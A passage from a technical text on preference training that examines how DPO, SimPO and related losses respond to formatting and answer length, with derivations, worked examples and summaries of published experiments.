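Without a reference model, the difference in log-probability caused by formatting affects the loss from the start of training. With the sums and β = 0.1, the starting loss is 0.708. With the averages and β = 2.5, a typical value for SimPO, it is 0.627 without SimPO's target margin. Pairs with a higher starting loss get larger updates, so formatting affects how much the policy initially learns from each pair. The gap between the sums also grows with the number of formatted phrases, and twenty such phrases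 would lower the sum for the bold version by about 5.9 relative to the plain one.

The reference model removes only this starting difference. Once training begins, a change in the log-probability of a bold mark counts towards the margin like a change for any other token.

Formatting at the start of a response also affects the cancellation. If two answers share their first 40 tokens, all 40 drop out of the DPO loss. If one begins with an extra space, a blank line or a bold mark, the answers differ from the first token, and the rest of the opening no longer cancels exactly. This can easily happen when the chosen and rejected answers come from different programs. A developer can avoid it by stripping accidental spaces and blank lines from both answers before tokenizing them.

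### How a format becomes a shortcut

Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset contain more bold text than the rejected ones, either because the labelers liked bold text or because the better answers happened to use it. The DPO loss is the same in either case. The updates for a bold mark add up across pairs because it is the same token every time, while the updates for the words point in many directions because the words vary from pair to pair.

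Suppose, for example, that training raises the probability of an opening bold mark from 0.05 to 0.5. Each mark then has a log-ratio of log 10, or about 2.3. Twenty bold phrases add 46 to the log-ratio of a chosen answer, which adds 4.6 to the margin at β = 0.1. If the rejected answer has no bold text and nothing else changes, the loss for this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.010. The weight of the pair's updates falls to a fiftieth of its starting value, so the policy learns little more from the content of the chosen answer.

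If bold text is about equally common in chosen and rejected answers, the training pushes toward and away from it largely offset each other. Masking the bold marks, as Saini and colleagues did, removes the direct incentive to write them. But their benchmarks measured overall quality, not how much formatting the trained models used.

### Experiments on format bias

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested in *From Lists to Emojis* whether judges of preference data favour particular formats. For each format, they made 200 pairs of otherwise identical answers by removing the format from answers that had it. An unbiased judge would prefer the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, three reward models and one model trained with DPO preferred the formatted version, as a percentage with ties counted as half a win.

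| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| Zephyr Beta (DPO) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 |

For Zephyr, Zhang and colleagues used the log-ratio of the whole response as the score, so this row measures DPO's implicit reward. The score favoured exclamation marks and disfavoured bold text. They attribute Zephyr's biases to its training data, a version of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models. Yet exclamation marks were slightly less common in that dataset's preferred answers than in its rejected ones, at 22.5% against 24.0%. Counting how often a format appears in preferred and rejected answers is therefore not always enough to predict what a model will learn.

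In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a set of UltraFeedback pairs and deleted all examples with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted answer preferred, and trained reward models on the result.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
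| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Like DPO, these models used the Bradley-Terry loss, but with a separate reward in place of the log-ratio. Only the format could explain the label in the added pairs, so the same number of ordinary pairs would probably have a weaker effect.

Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models to create data for DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and each reward model's highest-scored and lowest-scored answers to a prompt formed a pair. Before DPO, the model already used bold text and lists often. All four DPO-trained models used them more, including the one whose reward model was trained without added pairs.

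The effect was stronger when the policy wrote new answers during training. Starting from a model that used less formatting, Zhang and colleagues compared one round of DPO on 60,000 pairs with three rounds of 20,000, each using fresh answers from the current policy. The first small round produced about as much formatting as the single large one, and later rounds added more. PPO, which also trains on fresh answers, produced more formatting than the single round of DPO. Fresh answers can contain more of whatever the reward model scores highly, while a fixed dataset is limited to the formatting that the starting model produced.

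In a further test, deleting formatted answers removed 57% of the pairs and lowered the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues got better results from a reward model with two outputs, one trained to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, while accuracy on the difficult comparisons was 72.8%. They used the corrected model to rank existing chatbots, so their results do not show how a policy trained on its labels would behave.

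Correcting one bias may strengthen another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX with further training against several other biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated a similar shift in reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend measuring several features in the trained policy's own answers, because tests on a fixed set of responses can miss the change.

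## How answer length affects the comparison

Long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, but DPO compares log-ratios, which start at 0 for an answer of any length. Length starts to affect the log-ratios once training has changed the policy, because the changes add up token by token. People often confuse these two effects of length when they explain why DPO makes models write long answers.

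### Length magnifies the drift

Suppose that after some training, every token in both responses has a log-ratio of +0.01. Training has then raised the log-probability of both responses by the same amount per token. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected response has 100, their total log-ratios are 3.0 and 1.0, so the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.2. If every token has a log-ratio of −0.01 instead, the totals are −3.0 and −1.0, and the margin is −0.2.

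| Log-ratio of every token | Chosen 300, rejected 100: margin | Loss | Chosen 100, rejected 300: margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0.2 | 0.598 | −0.2 | 0.798 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| −0.01 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.2 | 0.598 |

In real pairs, the two responses also differ in their average log-ratio per token. Let a_w be this average for the chosen response and a_l for the rejected one. The margin then splits exactly into two parts:

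margin = β × [(|y_w| + |y_l|)/2 × (a_w − a_l) + (|y_w| − |y_l|) × (a_w + a_l)/2].

The first part measures how differently training has changed the token log-probabilities in the two responses. The second part is the difference in length multiplied by (a_w + a_l)/2, the drift that the two responses share. The second part is 0 if the lengths are equal or the shared drift is 0. In the running example after training, the two log-ratios differ by 0.82, of which 0.77 comes from the first part and 0.05 from the second. Length adds to the margin here because the rejected response is longer and the shared drift is slightly negative.

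The first part also grows with the average length of the pair. A pair of 600-token responses has twice the margin of a pair of 300-token responses with the same averages. This makes long pairs easier to separate, but it favours neither response.

### Does the sum reward long answers or restrain them?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that summing overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, similarly says that its version of DPO averages log-ratios because, with sums, the margin between responses of unequal length partly reflects length. By contrast, Roitman (2026) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that the sum can favour shorter responses,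 because longer sequences have lower log-probabilities.

Roitman's argument applies to losses that compare the policy's sums without a reference model. In DPO, subtracting the reference sums removes this disadvantage. In an example from the same book, the policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −15.3 and the rejected one −12.8. The reference model gives them −16.1 and −12.5, so the log-ratios are 0.8 and −0.3, and the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward despite its lower log-probability under the policy.

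Lu and colleagues' claim holds when the drift is positive. When the drift is negative, the extra length of a longer chosen response lowers the pair's margin. *Limite 1B* is right that the margin partly reflects length, but length can raise or lower it.

The sign of the drift depends on who wrote the responses. For responses sampled from the reference model, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that

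average log-ratio = −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. For responses sampled from the policy, the average is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is positive. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the optimal policy's log-ratio at β = 1 averages −0.123 over the reference model's answers and +0.121 over the policy's own.

A uniform rise of 0.01 per token can therefore occur in a particular pair, but not on average across everything the reference model writes. Negative drift is likely when the preference dataset consists of responses from the reference model or a similar one, as many do, and the reference model has been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, as is often done. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues observed this drift on summaries of Reddit posts. After fine-tuning on the chosen summaries, DPO lowered the average log-ratios of both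 chosen and rejected summaries. Without that fine-tuning, the chosen summaries' log-ratios stayed above 0.

### How length changes the updates

Answer length also affects how strongly DPO trains on a pair, because length changes the margin and a higher margin means weaker training. Lu and colleagues write that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, but in their own formula the weight, β × σ(−margin), falls as the margin rises.

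Suppose training has lowered the log-ratio of each token to −0.025 in the chosen response and −0.075 in the rejected one. The next table compares two such pairs at β = 0.1, one with a longer chosen response and one with a longer rejected response.

| | Chosen 300, rejected 100 | Chosen 100, rejected 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of the chosen response | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Log-ratio of the rejected response | −7.5 | −22.5 |
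| Margin | 0 | 2.0 |
| Weight | 0.050 | 0.012 |

The pair with the longer chosen response gets about four times the weight, although the policy distinguishes the responses equally well per token in both pairs. A negative drift can therefore make training favour longer answers even when the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of pair, while a positive drift would favour shorter ones. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the losses of 1,000 pairs with their length differences and concluded that DPO prioritizes pairs with longer chosen responses, a pattern that a negative drift would produce.

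Length also matters at the first update, when every log-ratio is still 0 and every pair has the same weight. A model usually has a realistic chance of stopping only at the end of a sentence. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 sentences and the rejected one has 7. In both, the policy gives the end token a probability of 0.4 after the last sentence and 0.05 after each earlier one.

At the 19 places where the chosen answer continues, DPO raises the probability of the next sentence's first token. This pushes the end token's logit down by 0.05 each time, or 0.95 in total. At the 6 places where the rejected answer continues, DPO pushes the end token's logit up by 0.05 each time, or 0.30 in total. Where the answers stop, the pushes are +0.6 for the chosen answer and −0.6 for the rejected answer, so they cancel. The net push is −0.65 before the common weight. If the model treats all sentence endings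 alike, it becomes less likely to stop, so its answers get longer. Swapping the labels reverses the sign, so a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would produce no net push at the start of training.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference training, similarly notes that the DPO gradient encourages verbosity if chosen responses are systematically longer. This bias comes from the data, but the summed form contributes to it by giving full weight to each of the 19 decisions to continue.

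### Gradients by probability and by log-probability

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a mathematical argument that DPO is sensitive to length whatever the data. They treat the loss as a function of two probabilities, π(y_w | x) and π(y_l | x), and differentiate with respect to each. Ignoring signs, the ratio of the derivatives is

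(∂loss/∂π(y_w | x)) / (∂loss/∂π(y_l | x)) = π(y_l | x) / π(y_w | x).

The less probable response has the larger derivative. Long responses usually have much lower probabilities, so Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO favours a chosen response if it is long. They argue that if the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly suppresses it and does little to promote the shorter chosen one.

The formula is correct, but it does not measure how strongly training pushes each response. Training changes the model's parameters, and a change in parameters alters a probability in proportion to the probability itself:

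∇π(y | x) = π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x).

Multiplying each derivative by its probability gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability. This is −β × σ(−margin) for the chosen response and +β × σ(−margin) for the rejected one, so the two are always equal in size.

The running example shows the cancellation. After some training, the policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.449 and the rejected one 0.150. The derivatives of the loss with respect to these probabilities are −0.107 and 0.321, so the second is three times as large in magnitude. Multiplying each derivative by its probability gives −0.048 and 0.048.

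For responses of ordinary length, the ratio of derivatives is extremely large. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −210 and the rejected one −70, the ratio is about 6 × 10⁶⁰. If the ratio measured the strength of the updates, DPO would have no noticeable direct effect on the rejected response.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also describes the imbalance, but incorrectly. It states that the derivative with respect to the rejected response's log-probability is larger when the chosen response is more probable. That is true of the derivatives with respect to probability, but the derivatives with respect to log-probability are equal in magnitude. Roitman correctly gives the gradient with one weight for both responses.

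Equal weights don't guarantee equal effects, because ∇ log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens. A 300-token response has three times as many terms as a 100-token one, but the terms can reinforce or cancel each other, so the total need not be three times as large. This difference depends on token counts and token probabilities, not on the tiny probability of the whole response. Liu and colleagues also plot the gap between the policy's two sums against the responses' lengths. The plot shows that raw sums fall with length, as expected. The reference model cancels most of this fall in the DPO loss.

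### Output length after DPO

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured how much DPO lengthens answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts, using the original DPO code and three values of β. The chosen responses in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

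| Dataset | Mean tokens, chosen | Mean tokens, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 79.6 | 75.7 | 5% |
| Summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | 8% |

On average, the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of β led to longer answers. In the dialogue experiment at β = 0.1, length almost doubled within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate judged by GPT-4 peaked at the same point. Further training made the answers longer but did not improve the win rate. GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers, so even the early gain may partly be due to length.

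Park and colleagues then tested whether the implicit reward favours longer answers. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's chosen and rejected responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers. They conclude that the implicit reward fits the training data without relying much on length, but favours long answers when it extrapolates beyond that data.

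This evidence is weaker than it looks. The implicit reward is computed from the policy itself, so it can't be an independent cause of the policy's behaviour. Log-ratios on the policy's own answers also tend to grow with length after any kind of training, because the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence, which can't be negative.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. It assumes that the log-ratios of different tokens are independent and small, so that their variance is about twice their mean. It also assumes that the policy's answers average 160 tokens with a standard deviation of 74, the spread of the chosen dialogue responses. Length then explains 34% of the variation in total log-ratio if the mean log-ratio per token is 0.03, and 46% if it is 0.05. Both figures assume no preference for length. Park and colleagues' range also includes models trained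 with an explicit length penalty, which supports the view that much of the correlation is automatic.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a pattern that this effect doesn't explain. They repeated the regression on the answers of Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the log-ratio in the smallest model than in the larger two. At every model size, it also explained more when training kept the policy closer to the reference model, whereas in the simplified calculation a smaller distance would weaken the correlation. The paper suggests that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies more on simple features such as length. This hypothesis gives extrapolation some support beyond the automatic correlation.

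The correlation matters when a DPO model labels its own answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used implicit rewards to choose winning and losing answers for further training, and the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Another round of DPO on this dataset can train the model to favour longer answers, even if the correlation began as a side effect of summing log-ratios.

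Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the trained policy's own answers for length bias, because measuring it only on the original dataset would miss this problem.

### Training on pairs with longer or shorter chosen answers

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length by selecting two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one set, the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one, and in the other it was always shorter. They used DPO to train Tulu 2 13B, an open model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, separately on each set and on the full dataset of about 61,000 pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the three resulting models on five benchmarks.

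| Benchmark | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 41.24 | 34.50 | 42.61 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 37.89 | 6.00 | 43.76 |
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 81.28 | 77.09 | 81.77 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 55.86 | 54.87 | 55.85 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 38.68 | 30.48 | 35.86 |
| Average | 50.99 | 40.59 | 51.97 |

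The average score was 49.69 before DPO. Training on longer chosen responses raised it slightly, while training on shorter ones lowered it by 9.1 points. IFEval accounts for about three fifths of the gap between the two sets, but every other score was also lower after training on shorter chosen responses.

Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to underestimated rewards. Selecting pairs by length also changes their content, so the test alone can't show whether the loss or the data caused the collapse. It is better to compare losses on the same pairs. With SamPO, their variant that samples equal numbers of token log-ratios from both responses, the set with shorter chosen responses gave an average of 49.73. The number of tokens in the sum therefore contributed to the collapse.

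Underestimated rewards may still be the wrong explanation, because underestimating a pair's margin increases its weight and makes DPO train on it more. A simpler possible explanation is that each of these pairs has more tokens whose probability DPO tries to lower than tokens whose probability it tries to raise. Lowering the probability of many tokens in otherwise fluent text can damage a model, as the failure of unlikelihood training showed. SamPO removes this imbalance. The test shows that length can affect quality, but it doesn't explain verbosity because the benchmark scores don't measure how long the trained models' answers were.

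### How much each cause explains

DPO can double the length of a model's answers even when the length difference in the data is only 5%, because it does not train the model to match the average chosen response. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), so a small β greatly amplifies small differences in reward.

A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. Assume that both responses in a pair come independently from the reference model and that each extra token adds a small amount s to the reward. Let v be the variance of the reference model's answer lengths for a given prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chosen response is then longer than the rejected one by about s × v on average. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of an answer with n tokens by exp(sn/β), which raises the average length by about s × v/β. Dividing the second result by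 the first eliminates s and v:

increase in average length ≈ average length gap in the data / β.

For Park and colleagues' two datasets, this gives the following increases.

| β | Dialogue (gap of 3.9 tokens) | Summaries (gap of 2.7 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 tokens | 5 tokens |
| 0.1 | 39 tokens | 27 tokens |
| 0.05 | 78 tokens | 54 tokens |

At β = 0.05, the dialogue answers would double in length and the summaries would more than double. The formula is only approximate for such large increases, and real training may stop before the optimum. But it reproduces the scale of Park and colleagues' result and the greater length at small β. RLHF has the same optimum, so this amplification is not specific to DPO. The amplification does require the preference for extra tokens to continue at lengths that are rare in the data.

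*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two sets of preference labels. One set always preferred the larger model's answer, while the other used GPT-4o's judgements of the responses. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts than training on the other set.

The choice of models that write the responses can introduce a much larger bias. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the share of pairs in which the chosen response was the longer one ranged from 48% to 87%.

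| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |

When Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback at β = 0.1, the models' answers on AlpacaEval 2 became 8–41% longer. UltraFeedback seems to be a counterexample, because *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* describes its length differences as almost unbiased. But by the formula above, an average gap of only 6.7 tokens could account for the 67-token increase in Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers, from 326 to 393 tokens. A gap of about 30 characters would be hard to see in a plot where differences run to thousands.

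DPO does not always make answers longer, so the summed loss is not enough on its own to lengthen them. On MT-Bench, Liu and colleagues' DPO version of Qwen2 7B Instruct wrote shorter answers than the original, at 321 tokens against 359. Lu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback, but its AlpacaEval 2 answers stayed almost the same length, at 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after.

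Changing the form of the loss can still have a large effect. Lu and colleagues compared three versions of it on Tulu 2 13B, using the same data.

| Training | Average answer in tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | |
| DPO with the sum | 372 | 110 |
| SamPO | 339 | 77 |
| Per-token average, rescaled by the pair's mean length | 283 | 21 |

SamPO and averaging both remove the direct dependence on the number of tokens, but SamPO eliminates 30% of the increase in length and averaging eliminates 81%. Averaging must therefore do more than correct for length, so 81% is not a reliable estimate of how much the sum contributes. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports a worse result for SamPO on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 for one with 8 billion, and SamPO lengthened them even more.

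Liu and colleagues gained some insight into how the sum contributes to verbosity by reducing the weight of the extra tokens in the longer response of each pair, a method they call LD-DPO. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, applying this only to chosen responses shortened the average answer by 41 tokens relative to DPO, applying it only to rejected responses shortened it by 42, and applying it to both shortened it by 85. Long rejected responses therefore contributed about as much to verbosity as long chosen ones, which Liu and colleagues had expected to be the main cause.

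This second result is surprising, because the extra tokens of a long rejected response should push the policy towards stopping earlier. A likely explanation is that each pair's weight falls as its margin grows. When the drift is negative, a long rejected response quickly produces a large margin, so the policy soon stops learning from the short chosen response. Reducing the weight of the extra tokens keeps the margin smaller, so the policy learns from the chosen response for longer.

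The evidence best supports biased data as the main cause of long answers, because even a small preference for length in the data can make answers much longer at the usual values of β. Summing log-probabilities over tokens can strengthen the effect through the number of tokens and the weights of the pairs, but the size of its contribution varies too much between experiments to give a single estimate. Extrapolation helps explain how answers become longer than those in the dataset, though the correlation on the policy's own outputs makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

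## Averaging over tokens instead of summing

Length normalization divides each response's score by its number of tokens, so that a preference loss compares per-token averages. Some methods average the policy's log-probabilities without a reference model, while length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratios. The reference model already cancels most of the difference between the raw sums of a short and a long response, so averaging corrects a smaller difference in DPO than in the reference-free losses.

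### Losses without a reference model

Let s_w and s_l be the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and let m_w and m_l be their per-token averages. Meng and colleagues list the main reference-free losses, which have these terms:

| Method | Score | Preference term | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | average | max(0, m_l − m_w) | −λ s_w |
| ORPO | average | −λ log σ(o_w − o_l) | −m_w |
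| SimPO | average | −log σ(β m_w − β m_l − γ) | none |
| SLiC-HF | sum | max(0, δ − s_w + s_l) | −λ s_w |
| CPO | sum | −log σ(β s_w − β s_l) | −λ s_w |

The preference term of RRHF falls to 0 once the chosen response has the higher average log-probability. SLiC-HF uses sums, and its preference term falls to 0 once the chosen response leads by at least δ. CPO is the DPO loss without the reference sums, plus a likelihood term. SimPO uses CPO's preference term with averages instead of sums and adds a target margin γ. ORPO compares log-odds, o = log[p/(1 − p)], where p = eᵐ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The likelihood terms raise the probability of the chosen response, as supervised fine-tuning does, and λ sets the balance between the preference and likelihood terms.

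In the running example, before training, the chosen answer's log-probability is 0.280 higher than the rejected answer's when summed over tokens, but 0.080 lower when averaged. CPO uses the sum and therefore starts with the pair in the right order, while RRHF, ORPO and SimPO use the average and start with it in the wrong order.

Sums cause a more serious problem in real pairs, whose lengths can differ by hundreds of tokens. Suppose one response has 200 tokens, the other has 300, and every token has a log-probability of −0.7. The sums are then −140 and −210. At β = 0.1, CPO's preference term gives the following results.

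| | Chosen 200, rejected 300 | Chosen 300, rejected 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 7 | −7 |
| Loss | 0.001 | 7.001 |
| Weight of the update | 0.0001 | 0.0999 |

The second pair gets about 1,100 times the weight of the first, although the model predicts the tokens of all four responses equally well. Training therefore does little to raise the probability of the short chosen response and much more to raise that of the long one. With averages, both pairs start with a margin of 0. The margins also start at 0 in DPO, because the policy and the reference model have the same sums at the start.

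The difference also shows up if we treat the reference-free losses as DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V. The average log-ratio of a response is then m + log V, and log V cancels between the two responses, so SimPO with γ = 0 is exactly length-normalized DPO with this reference. With sums, the log-ratio is s + |y| log V, and the |y| log V terms cancel only if the responses have equal lengths. CPO omits this term. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, log V ≈ 11.76, so CPO's preference term is equivalent to DPO with a uniform reference and a penalty of 11.76β for every token in a response.

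A uniform reference carries no information about fluent text, so nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the policy close to its starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. They warn that a policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than an ordinary DPO program, though a DPO program can match the memory saving by computing the reference sums in advance.

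### The case for averaging in SimPO

Meng and colleagues argue that a training score should match the quantity that guides generation, which they describe as approximately the average log-probability. DPO's implicit reward often ranks responses differently from this average. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

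This argument applies to some forms of beam search, which rank finished responses by their average log-probability per token. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the average, since it produces each response with the probability given by the sum of its token log-probabilities. Greedy decoding doesn't use it either, since it just picks the most probable token at each step. Meng and colleagues used sampling for AlpacaEval 2 and greedy decoding for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, so a better match with generation is unlikely to explain their results on these benchmarks. Removing the initial length effect is a stronger reason to average.

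When the loss on a pair is 0.693, the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by γ/β, where γ is the target margin. The four main experiments used β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6, so this gap ranged from 0.12 to 0.8. At a gap of 0.8, the geometric mean probability of the chosen tokens is 2.2 times that of the rejected ones. Raising γ improved the ranking of held-out pairs, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell.

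### Averaging the log-ratio

In length-normalized DPO, the margin is

β × (a_w − a_l),

where a_w and a_l are the average log-ratios per token, as in the discussion of drift above. The gradient for one pair is

−β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − ∇ log π(y_l | x)/|y_l|].

Averaging makes each token's weight inversely proportional to the length of its response. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, each rejected token gets three times the weight of a chosen token, and the two responses have equal total weight. With summing, all the tokens have the same weight, so the chosen response has three times the total weight of the rejected one. Averaging also changes the balance between pairs. If two pairs have the same margin, a token in a 50-token response from one pair has ten times the weight of a token in a 500-token response from the other.

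The variant that Lu and colleagues tested on Tulu 2 13B corrects the balance between pairs by multiplying the difference by the pair's mean length:

β × (|y_w| + |y_l|)/2 × (a_w − a_l).

This is the first part of the DPO margin in the decomposition above. The variant removes the second part, which is the difference in length multiplied by the shared drift.

*Limite 1B* credits length-normalized DPO to Ahrabian and colleagues, whose method is called LN-DPO. Meng and colleagues tested the same formula in an appendix dated July 2024, after other researchers asked whether SimPO's changes would also help DPO.

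### Converting β

A value of β for sums cannot be reused for averages. If both responses have L tokens, the averaged margin is the summed margin divided by L, apart from β. The two losses are then identical if

averaged β = L × summed β.

A summed β of 0.1 therefore corresponds to an averaged β of 10 for 100-token responses and 30 for 300-token responses. The next table converts averaged β to summed β.

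| Averaged β | Summed β at 50 tokens | At 300 tokens | At 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (SimPO) | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.0005 |
| 5 (*Limite 1B*) | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| 10 (a later SimPO run) | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.002 |

For SimPO, the equivalent β is that of a summed loss without a reference model, such as CPO, so it does not measure how strongly SimPO keeps the policy close to its starting point. For length-normalized DPO, the table shows that a fixed β restrains long responses less per token than the usual summed β of 0.1 would. An averaged β of 5 matches a summed β of 0.1 only for a 50-token response.

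The conversion is exact only when both responses in a pair have L tokens. If response lengths vary across the dataset, one averaged β corresponds to a different summed β for each length. Khorasani and colleagues therefore warn that matching the two β values numerically does not give equal KL regularization.

If a β of 0.1 chosen for the summed loss is used unchanged in an averaged loss, the margins stay near 0, and the weight σ(−margin) stays near one half. Training then keeps pushing the two responses apart almost as strongly as at the start, much like the unlikelihood training that DPO's weight is meant to prevent. The gradient is also 300 times too small, but Adam, the usual optimizer, largely compensates for this by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients.

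### The policy that averaging aims at

The usual DPO derivation fails for averages because β log Z(x)/|y| does not cancel. Length-normalized DPO needs a different relation between reward and policy:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + c(x).

The number c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model and leaves the averaged loss. Solving for the policy gives

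π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(|y| × (r(x, y) − c(x))/β).

The value of c(x) must make these probabilities add up to 1. If response length is limited, the total falls continuously from infinity to 0 as c(x) rises, so exactly one value works. Length-normalized DPO can then represent any Bradley-Terry preferences, as DPO can. Without a length limit, the total may jump from infinity to less than 1, in which case no value works.

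Length remains in the formula. A response gains probability if its reward is above c(x) and loses probability if it is below, and for the same reward, a longer response gains or loses more. By contrast, DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities of two responses with equal rewards by the same factor, whatever their lengths.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, each with a reference probability of 0.25. Two are good, with a reward of 1, and two are poor, with a reward of 0. The average length is 20 tokens, so a β of 20 with averaging corresponds to a β of 1 with summing. Solving for c(x) gives 0.645.

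| Answer | Reference | DPO optimum, β = 1 | Averaged optimum, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 10 tokens | 0.250 | 0.366 | 0.298 |
| Good, 30 tokens | 0.250 | 0.366 | 0.426 |
| Poor, 10 tokens | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.181 |
| Poor, 30 tokens | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.095 |

Averaging favours the long good answer over the short good one and the short poor answer over the long poor one. The two effects nearly balance here, so the average length rises only from 20 to 20.4 tokens. As β approaches 0, the probability of the poor answers approaches 0 under both losses. DPO's summed loss then treats the two good answers equally, giving each a probability of 0.5, while the averaged loss gives the long one 0.655 and the short one 0.345.

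The averaged optimum also maximizes a quantity of its own. For a given c(x), the policy above maximizes the average of |y| × (r − c) minus β times the KL divergence, and the maximum is β log 1 = 0. No policy can therefore exceed c(x) on the ratio

(average of |y| × r − β × KL) / (average of |y|),

and the optimal policy reaches it. If we read r as a reward per token, |y| × r is the total reward of a response, and c(x) is the best achievable net reward per token generated. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, similarly suggest that length normalization maximizes the average reward per token at the expense of the total. The exact quantity is a ratio of two averages, which can differ from the average of each response's own ratio.

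A preference for length in the data also survives averaging. As estimated above, if each extra token adds s to the reward and the reference model's answer lengths have variance v, DPO's optimum lengthens answers by about s × v/β. The same approximation for the averaged loss, with β converted at the mean length L and lengths spread symmetrically around it, gives

s × v/(summed β) × (1 − v/L²).

If the standard deviation is a third of the mean, the increase at the averaged optimum is 89% of DPO's. But in Lu and colleagues' experiment with Tulu 2 13B, the rescaled average eliminated 81% of the increase. The two optima are too similar to explain such a large reduction, so most of it must come from how the loss behaves during a short training run.

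### Removing the average from SimPO

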